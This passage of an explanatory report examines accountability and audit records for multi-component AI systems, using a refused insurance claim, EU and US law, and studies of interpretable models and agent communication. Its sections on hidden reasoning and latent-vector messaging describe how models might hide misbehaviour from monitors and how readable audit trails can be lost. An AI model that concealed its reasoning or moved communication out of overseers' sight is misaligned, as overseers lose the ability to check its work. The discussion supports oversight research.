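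Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a typical internal audit, with a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs, would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a model with assumed values, such as a 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds, rather than from measurements of real audits.

The lowest-grade rule has an acknowledged weakness. It treats a 2 for the auditor's control as equivalent to a 2 for the evidence, but nothing guarantees that they represent similar levels of assurance. Splitting one level into two could change an audit's grade even if the audit itself stayed the same. The three separate grades are probably more useful to a regulator than the single number.

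Even top grades don't show how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of monitoring software that stopped reading web pages after 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of the shortened page can be genuine, but it is evidence only about the part the software read. They want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered, and what it left out and why. The insurer's gateway log, for instance, might state that it covers every call to the risk scorer but none of the calls the vendor makes to its own suppliers.

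## Who answers for an error that passes through several components?

A complete record could show that the document reader turned "burst pipe" into "water leak", but it wouldn't settle who has to put things right, because that also depends on contracts and law. The policyholder has a fairly simple case against the insurer, which promised to cover burst pipes. It is much harder to make the companies whose components produced the letter explain their parts in it, and new laws in Europe and the United States apply to the components of a deployed system only in some cases.

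### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing raises this problem because software is usually built by groups and often includes components that others wrote. She listed three more barriers to accountability: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisit all four barriers for machine learning and describe new difficulties.

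Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that in 1996 a software vendor would combine components into one product and ship it, whereas suppliers of AI components now often run them on their own machines and sell access. Each supplier therefore still controls its part while the whole system is in use.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along the chain. A company generally knows the organizations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organizations deal with, but little beyond that. For example, universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the software wrongly flagged a student, the student would know about the university and maybe the software company, but would have little reason to suspect that Amazon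 was involved.

One component's output can determine which component the system calls next, so the companies involved may not be fully known until the run ends. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have done relatively little to document who supplies whom in practice.

Unequal bargaining power makes this worse. A large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for a critical part of its business. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers use this advantage to offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that let them change the service and disclaim liability for what happens through it.

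### Causing, preventing and answering

People arguing about responsibility often mix up three questions: who caused the error, who could have prevented it, and who must answer for it in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, which is mostly about who has to pay.

For the refused claim, each question could have a different answer. The document reader caused the error, in the sense that it received the right words and returned the wrong ones. The insurer could have prevented the refusal by having someone compare the letter with the original form. The reader's developer might also have prevented it with better testing. But the insurer has to answer to the policyholder, because the policy is a contract between them.

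To get her $4,000, she therefore needs to show that the pipe burst, not which component was faulty. Finding the faulty component matters more when the insurer wants to recover its money from a supplier, or when a regulator wants to know how many other customers received the same letter.

Calling a system "autonomous" can obscure all three questions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that blaming a failure on a system's autonomous behaviour seems to explain it without identifying anyone responsible. People chose the system's objectives, its permissions and where to use it. At the insurer, somebody decided that a score above 0.8 means "high risk", and that decision is open to question even if no component malfunctioned.

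### Who should answer?

The simplest proposal is to hold the deployer, the company that uses the system on other people, answerable. The best argument for this is that an injured person can find the deployer. The policyholder knows her insurer but may never have heard of the scorer's vendor. The insurer also chose the components, profits from the system and can try to recover its losses from suppliers. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, notes that the many-hands problem has prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless.

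The main objection to holding the deployer liable is that it may be unable to fix the fault. Cobbe and colleagues point out that customers typically can't see how a provider trained or tested its model, let alone change the model. A law that makes customers vouch for the model may encourage them to pretend they can, while shielding the company that built it. Liability could still lead an insurer to stop using a bad scorer, but a small insurer might have no better one to switch to.

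Blame can also fall further down, on an employee. AIhub describes Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, imagine a therapist who supervises several language models and steps in only when one produces an output on a list of warning signs. The therapist is responsible but has little power to intervene in time. A claims handler who approves 50 letters in a batch is in a similar position.

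A second proposal is to spread duties along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends allocating responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is attractive because the companies best able to prevent a fault would have the duty to do so. For example, the developer of the reader would have to test it on bad photographs, and the insurer would have to decide sensibly what to do with a high score.

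Allocating responsibility this way requires information that a modular system tends to lose. The same paper observes that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and may not realise that they have created a risk. If the policyholder had to prove each company's share before anyone paid her, she would probably get nothing.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez want regulators to pay much more attention to the infrastructure layer, the large models on which many applications depend. Even the developers only weakly understand the new abilities and flaws that come with each revision. A fault in one model can affect thousands of applications, so dealing with it once, at the source, is more efficient. Percy and d'Avila Garcez suggest licensing suppliers, certifying models, setting up independent safety bodies and requiring incident reports, and think these measures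 have a larger role to play than audits of the companies that rent the models.

This wouldn't prevent many of the failures that arise in use. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a model's developer can't anticipate everything customers will use it for, and an orchestrator could still cut the burst-pipe clause from a prompt before sending it to a certified language model. Percy and d'Avila Garcez accept that no single mechanism is enough.

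The proposals are compatible, and each seems best suited to a different purpose. Holding the deployer answerable is the best way to compensate people quickly. Duties along the chain are more useful for helping the deployer get evidence and recover its costs. Rules for the infrastructure layer suit faults that many systems share.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines all of these approaches, but its logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. It puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has one developed and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. An insurer that assembles a system for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

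Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that count as high-risk. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't mention home insurance claims, so the system that refused the burst-pipe claim is probably exempt from the logging rules.

Suppose instead that the insurer uses similar components to price health insurance. Article 12 would then require the system to be capable of recording "events" automatically throughout its lifetime. The Act doesn't define an event. It requires the recording of events relevant to three purposes:

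- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other providers must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

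Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, reasoning text or activations. A regulator could argue that reasoning text helps identify risks, and might well expect a provider that has this text to keep it. But the article's term "events" describes calls, outputs and approvals much more naturally than it describes the numbers inside a neural network. The article doesn't require a supplier to hand over reasoning that it withholds from customers.

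Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. The insurer would have to keep its orchestrator's log but not the vendor's log or OpenAI's hidden reasoning, which it does not control.

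Whether the suppliers must keep their own logs depends on what they sell. A scorer that its vendor markets for pricing health insurance would probably be a high-risk system itself, which would give the vendor a provider's logging duties. A general-purpose language model or a document reader probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

### Duties between suppliers

Article 25 governs relations between these companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, amended it in some important ways.

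Under the amended text, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

A company can also become the provider of a system that somebody else built, for instance by giving it a new, high-risk purpose. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the original provider must then supply the technical documentation needed to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Companies that breach their duties under either rule now face fines under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide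 annual turnover.

These rules partly meet an objection that Cobbe and colleagues raised against the draft Act in 2023. They feared that a company several steps down the chain would become responsible for how another company had trained a model, while the company that trained it would have no obligations. But the original provider doesn't have to help a new provider if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It could presumably do that with a sentence in its terms of service, much like the disclaimers Cobbe and colleagues describe.

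The written agreement may also fall short, because it only has to cover what the provider needs to comply with the Act, and an auditor may need more than that to explain one decision. For example, a vendor might supply test results and a list of known weaknesses but no record of what raised a particular customer's score.

These duties do not apply until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only the standard on quality management had appeared.

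The rules apply to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. It isn't clear whether a supplier replacing a model without notice would count as a significant change to the whole system.

### When the evidence is missing or too complex

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensation and treats software as a product. Each country applies it through its own laws to products marketed after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid insurance claim.

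It could still apply to the flood in the policyholder's kitchen. Suppose she had a smart valve that uses another company's model to detect leaks, and the valve failed to close when the pipe burst. If she sues the manufacturer, the directive works roughly like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to take trade secrets into account.
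3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the valve was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, the case may still be too technically complex for her to prove without excessive difficulty. The court then presumes the defect, its link to the damage, or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

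The directive explicitly covers components. If a defect in the leak-detecting model made the valve defective, the policyholder can sue the model's developer as well as the valve's manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer controlled the model's inclusion. Where both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. This deals with much of the many-hands problem, because a dispute over their shares doesn't have to delay her payment.

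The disclosure rule seems to have a gap, since a manufacturer can't disclose a log that never existed. Taken alone, the rule might even reward companies for recording less. The presumption for complex cases reduces that incentive, as does another that applies when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's introductory text, this includes a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. A missing log could therefore help the claimant, but mainly where another law, such as the AI Act, required the product to be able to produce it.

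The directive doesn't cover every kind of claim against an AI company. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over someone's fault, but Medsker and Virmani note that the Commission has since withdrawn it.

### US state laws on frontier developers

Three American states regulate the infrastructure layer. Their laws apply to the developers of the most advanced models and are mostly about catastrophic risks.

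| State law | Main evidence it produces | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Law in effect from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

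The dates and reporting periods for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

These laws apply to a deployed system only through the developer of its frontier model. They don't require the insurer to log its prompts or the vendor to explain its scorer. They also address harms far larger than a wrongful refusal. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

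California's law does mention modular systems, in an exception for harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software. The risk of such harm isn't catastrophic under the law if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The exception is reasonable, because a developer shouldn't have to answer for every program that uses its model. But the developer may need to know what the model contributed to tell whether the exception applies, and that information is often in someone else's logs.

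### The Minab school strike

The same questions about responsibility arose in 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28. A strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These are still allegations, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

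Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but that doesn't establish that Claude had any part in selecting the school. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

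These accounts could all be true. If someone gave Maven an old record that listed the school as a military building, all the software might have worked as designed, and people might still have relied on it too much. Palantir's statement doesn't prove that the software worked properly, since the public hasn't seen the evidence needed to prove it.

Amodei's answer fits what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Anthropic supplied a model, Palantir supplied the system around it, and the military used the system. The company that knows most about the model may know very little about a particular strike. When a person makes the final decision, it is clearer who should answer for the strike, but that doesn't show what the person saw on the screen or which component put it there.

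A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked on them at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. A record of who reviewed that target, for how long and with what information would be much more useful.

The laws described above are of little help here. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and California's definition of a catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Any full account will probably have to come from the Pentagon, Congress or the courts.

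### What each side can be made to produce

The policyholder's own dispute is simpler, but she may still want to know why the insurer refused her. If she and both companies are in the EU, data protection law is more likely to help her than the AI Act. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for high-risk uses, so it probably wouldn't help her.

She can ask the insurer for the personal data it holds about her, which should include the 0.82. She can also ask who received her data. Cobbe and colleagues note that EU law entitles people to know the recipients' identities, or only their general categories if the company doesn't know who they were. She may first learn from the answer that the vendor exists.

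If the decision was fully automated and affected her significantly, the insurer must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain how it actually used the person's data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The right to an explanation might not apply if a claims handler genuinely reviewed the letter.

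The vendor may owe her an explanation too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Producing a score of 0.82 could qualify in a system that treats everything above 0.8 as high risk. The vendor might reply that it only processes data on the insurer's instructions, a term AI providers typically put in their contracts. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that the court looks at who actually controls the processing, not just at the contract's terms.

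| Who | What they may have to produce | Who can require it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Her claim form, the plumber's invoice and any photographs of the pipe | The insurer, under the policy, or a court | Anything about how the system worked |
| Insurer | The letter, her personal data, the score and any logs it kept | The policyholder for her own data; a court or regulator for more | The prompt, if nobody saved it |
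| Scorer's vendor | The data it received about her, and perhaps how it produced the score | The insurer, under their contract; the policyholder, if data protection law makes the vendor responsible to her; or a court | Deleted records, and details that a court protects as trade secrets |

None of these rights can recover a prompt that the insurer discarded on Tuesday. A court could still order the insurer to pay, because the form and the invoice show that the pipe burst. In the United States, the policyholder could sue and then demand the insurer's documents and subpoena the vendor's, but few people would pay a lawyer and a technical expert over $4,000.

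The insurer mostly depends on its contract with the vendor. Since home insurance claims aren't a high-risk use, Article 25 doesn't require the two companies to agree on access to information. The insurer could still ask the vendor to keep the inputs, the scorer's version and the main factors behind each score for as long as policyholders can complain. A large insurer might get those terms, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

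## What does visibility cost in performance, privacy and money?

The risk scorer's vendor may resist a contract like that, arguing that a scorer it could explain would be less accurate and that records are expensive to keep and dangerous if leaked. How far this is true depends on what the insurer wants to see. A readable risk scorer may be almost as accurate as an unreadable one, but agents that write to each other in words can take several times as long as agents that exchange vectors.

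### Components built to be readable

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that readable models are often as accurate as less readable ones on tabular data, where every column (such as the age of a house or the number of earlier claims) already means something to a person. In one of her examples, a few short rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as the reoffending tool COMPAS.

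The insurer can check whether this holds for its own claims. The vendor would fit a simple points-based scorecard to the same data, and the insurer would compare the two scorers on claims that were not used to build either one. If the scorecard does as well, the insurer could use it and see which items produced a score of 0.82. It is harder to argue for a simple replacement for the document reader, which starts from the pixels of a scan.

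For pictures and text, some researchers have tried to make the structure of the system readable. A neural module network divides a question among small networks with named jobs. Given two photographs and the sentence "All the dogs are black", it works like this:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a program: count the dogs, count the black dogs, and compare.
2. A "find" module looks at the boxes that another program has drawn around objects, and gives each box a probability of containing a dog.
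3. A "filter" module keeps the probabilities high only for the black dogs.
4. "Count" modules turn the two sets of probabilities into numbers, and a last module checks whether they are equal.

The modules' outputs are not necessarily a reliable audit trail, because developers typically train the modules on the final answer alone. Nothing in that training forces a module called "find" to find the right objects. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) had experts mark the correct output of each module in 536 examples, and the modules' actual outputs were often different. In one case, "find" missed one of the dogs because it was also doing part of the filter module's job, and the network still gave the right answer.

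| Design | Accuracy | Faithfulness of the modules (at most 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided network | 71.7% | Not applicable |
| Modules, with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with extra training and less context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter received the picture itself, so it could do the other modules' work. The restricted one received only the boxes and their probabilities. In the last design, Subramanian and colleagues also trained "find" and "filter" on their own tasks and gave each module only its own part of the sentence. That design was three percentage points less accurate than the undivided network, and its modules were still far from doing exactly what their names suggest.

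On questions about written passages, however, training the modules on their individual tasks made them more faithful and raised the main performance score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The score rose from 32.3 to 78.3 on kinds of question that were missing from the training data, but on questions about pictures, the more faithful networks did no better with unfamiliar questions.

The insurer's suppliers presumably trained their components separately, so the language model is less likely to have taken over the reader's job during training. It could still do that job at run time if the orchestrator passes it the scan. The reader's output would then be a poor guide to what the language model relied on.

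### Concepts that carry more than their names

In a concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, one network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a second network predicts the answer from those scores. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of whiskers and a tail leading to "cat". For a photograph of water damage, the concepts might be "split pipe", "corroded joint" and "old stains". An auditor could read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the decision changed.

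The second network can't use anything the concepts leave out, which can make it less accurate. Suppose 100 photographs show old stains but neither a split pipe nor a corroded joint, and 70 of them come from slow leaks. If the network has only those three facts, its best policy is to label all 100 as slow leaks, and it gets 30 wrong. Mould in the pictures might have settled most of those cases, but it wasn't one of the concepts.

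Some designs recover the lost accuracy with a side channel that lets extra information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that information about the answer can then reach the prediction directly. As a result, the auditor can no longer tell from the concept scores alone why the model made its decision.

Information can also reach the second network without a side channel. The concept scores are usually decimals, so the first network might score "old stains" at 0.91 when there is mould and 0.88 when there isn't, and the second network can learn the difference. Researchers call this leakage. One countermeasure, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every score to yes or no before the second network receives it.

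*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures the leakage through each concept as

max(0, *I*(*ĉ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*)),

where *y* is the right answer, *c* is the concept's true value and *ĉ* is the model's score for it. *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is the amount of it that the concept removes. If the true presence of old stains removes 20% of the uncertainty about the cause, but the model's score for old stains removes 26%, the leakage is 0.06.

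*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and about twice that for two later designs. A fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that the concepts explain the answer.

Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the labels no longer describe the pictures, and train the model again. A model that relied only on its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test and found that one existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that if the classes are easy enough to separate, a large enough set of completely random "concepts" will probably preserve the model's accuracy. In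 that case, good accuracy is no evidence that the concepts match their labels.

### Text or vectors between agents

Language-model agents that work together usually write to each other. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, notes that this text also serves as an audit log. But communicating this way is slow, because the sender has to produce its message one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it.

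Text loses information too. Liu estimates that a token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state (the vector a model computes for one token at one layer) can hold more than 40,000. That vector may reflect the model's uncertainty and alternatives it did not output.

Researchers first tried reasoning without words inside a single model. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model uses its last hidden state, a vector, directly as its next input instead of turning it into a word. Training starts with ordinary written reasoning and replaces one more step with vectors at each stage.

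A written step commits the model to one path, but a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on tasks that need a lot of search, such as logic puzzles with many linked statements. The puzzle experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the idea to teams of agents. In their system, LatentMAS, each agent reasons in vectors and passes its key/value cache (the numbers a model stores as it reads) to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. The paper's headline 14.6% gain in accuracy is over a single model. Compared with the same teams exchanging text, the average gain was 2.8% for agents in a chain and 4.6% for specialists reporting to a summariser.

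LatentMAS used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than the text-based teams and ran about four times as fast. On a set of school maths problems, for instance, it cut the output of a chain of 14-billion-parameter models from 3,324 tokens to 644 and raised accuracy from 93.8% to 95.2%.

Other methods translate or blend caches so that different models can share them, as in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) and *Think Before You Speak* (2026). Liu warns that differences in hardware, models and definitions of delay make the figures hard to compare.

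| Source | Reported accuracy | Reported speed against text |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.8% to 4.6% higher than text, on average | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| *Cache-to-Cache* | About 3.1% to 5.4% higher than text | 2.5 times as fast |
| Rossi and colleagues | 7.5% improvement in F1, an answer-quality score | 8.5 times as fast |
| *Think Before You Speak* | Up to 8.6 points higher with a shared cache | First token up to 12.2 times sooner |

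For these systems, readable messages add a lot of time and usually reduce accuracy only a little. Without them, a log of a four-agent run might contain the question, the agents' instructions and the final answer, but nothing the first three agents contributed.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial replacement, a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context. In 100 maths problems, this text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right and wrong in 18 of the 20 where it wasn't, so it is a useful warning sign. But the text is produced alongside the message that the next agent receives and isn't part of it. An agent that finds a problem hard may well make mistakes in both the text and the message. Writing the text also reverses much of the reduction in token use.

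It isn't clear how much these vectors communicate. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced an agent's message with one the same agent had produced for a different problem. On a set of harder maths problems, the original messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and messages from the wrong problems still raised it by 8.33 points. More than half of the benefit therefore didn't depend on what the message contained about the problem.

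An auditor could use the same swap to test whether a message's content mattered, without being able to read it. This requires a working copy of the system and the original vectors. Rerunning the agents with the same weights and all the original inputs might recover the vectors, since LatentMAS chooses no words at random until the last agent writes. The recovered vectors may be less exact than activations recomputed from recorded text, because each vector feeds into the next and rounding errors could build up, whereas recorded text fixes the input token at every step.

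Even a perfect recovery would give the auditor a huge set of numbers without a readable explanation, so the auditor would need probes or similar methods to interpret them.

The insurer is unlikely to face a choice between text and vectors with its current suppliers. Sharing vectors requires access to both models' internals, which a company selling a closed model has little reason to give. Liu recommends text where different organisations have to work together or people need to oversee the result. Auditors are more likely to lose visibility in a product that one company builds entirely from its own models.

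Something similar may be happening inside single models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could. Press reports attributed this to a "looped" design that lets the model reason more without writing it down, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed these reports. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to reason in vectors as Coconut does.

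### Why providers withhold reasoning

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the provider may hide the text from customers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning as reasons for hiding the text, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

The competitive worry is that rivals could train their own models on the text, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct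 Claude's reasoning.

This is Anthropic's own account, but it suggests that rivals value reasoning text and that hiding the text offers limited protection, because rivals can also train on ordinary answers.

OpenAI's other main argument is that a model's reasoning is more likely to reveal misbehaviour if customers can't see it. If they could, a developer might feel pressure to train the model to make its reasoning more presentable. OpenAI warns that such training can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. It therefore wanted to leave the reasoning untrained for monitoring, and it didn't want to show customers the untrained version.

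This is a good argument against grading the reasoning, but a weaker one against showing it. A developer could show the text without grading it, and OpenAI already shows the raw reasoning to gpt-oss operators. It is unclear whether a company would resist pressure to grade the reasoning once customers complained about what they read.

Customers have several objections to the secrecy. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes that customers check their bills by estimating the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. This might reveal gross overcharging, but it can't recover what the model wrote.

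A provider that keeps a model's reasoning secret also prevents anyone else from checking that reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

One compromise is to publish an altered version of the model's reasoning trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes the model's asides to itself and rearranges its intermediate conclusions. In the paper's experiments, the altered traces were consistently less useful than the originals for training a rival model. Customers would probably learn more from an altered trace than from a brief summary. An auditor should be more cautious, because the rewording might remove or move a remark such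 as "score above 0.8, so look for a ground to refuse".

Davies and Bearman would instead give the raw text to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the developers. This limits the risk of copying and the spread of dangerous information that sometimes appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind says it may grant such access when a specific safety check justifies it.

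None of those arrangements was designed for a dispute over a kitchen. But a rival would learn very little if OpenAI decrypted one saved block of reasoning for an independent auditor, so fear of distillation is a poor reason to refuse.

### What it costs to keep records

Storing text is cheap. By the earlier estimate, a year of the insurer's runs would take up 8 GB as tokens and at least 2.6 petabytes as activations. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the tokens would cost 16 cents a month and storing the activations at least $52,000. The few milliseconds of delay at the Aegis gateway suggest that recording also has little effect on speed.

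The larger burdens come from what the text contains. The insurer's prompts include names, addresses, photographs of people's homes and perhaps details of their finances. They may also include the vendor's confidential scoring factors and the insurer's own instructions. Somebody has to control access, answer customers' requests for their data and deal with any breach. A court can also demand records that the insurer would have preferred to delete.

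In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* explains that the order was meant to let the newspaper look for evidence of copyright violation. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

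OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that policy for users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and for business customers of its API. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach based on speculation. The company stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

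A plaintiff can't examine a chat that the defendant has deleted, and nobody could know in advance which chats would matter. But the order preserved private chats that a vast number of people unconnected to the lawsuit had asked OpenAI to delete.

The blanket preservation duty ended on September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the news publishers had identified. These terms are much closer to what a targeted order might have required from the start.

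The order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve. This gave them the most privacy but also left them with the least evidence if something went wrong. Customers whose logs OpenAI did preserve couldn't necessarily use them to investigate an error, because OpenAI could use those copies only to meet its legal obligations. If the insurer's refused claim had been in those logs, an auditor might have known about the record but been unable to read it.

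### How much should the insurer record?

The insurer can reduce these costs by keeping fewer records or keeping them for less time. Suppose it handles 200,000 claims a year and refuses 20,000 of them.

| Policy | Full records kept | Chance of finding a disputed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Record everything indefinitely | 200,000 more each year | 100% |
| Record a random 5% of claims | 10,000 more each year | 5% |
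| Record refusals only | 20,000 more each year | 100% |
| Record everything for 90 days, and longer after a complaint | About 49,000 at a time, plus disputed claims | 100% for complaints within 90 days, otherwise 0% |

Recording everything helps an auditor most, but it also does the most harm to privacy. The collection of records grows every year, although most of the claims in it will never cause a dispute.

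A random sample is good for measuring rates. If reviewers found errors in 8% of 10,000 sampled claims, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points. The sample is much worse at catching rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would occur about 20 times a year, and the chance that a 5% sample misses all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The sample would also leave 95% of disputed refusals without a record. The insurer has to choose the sample before it knows how the claims turn out, or it could leave out claims that reflect badly on it.

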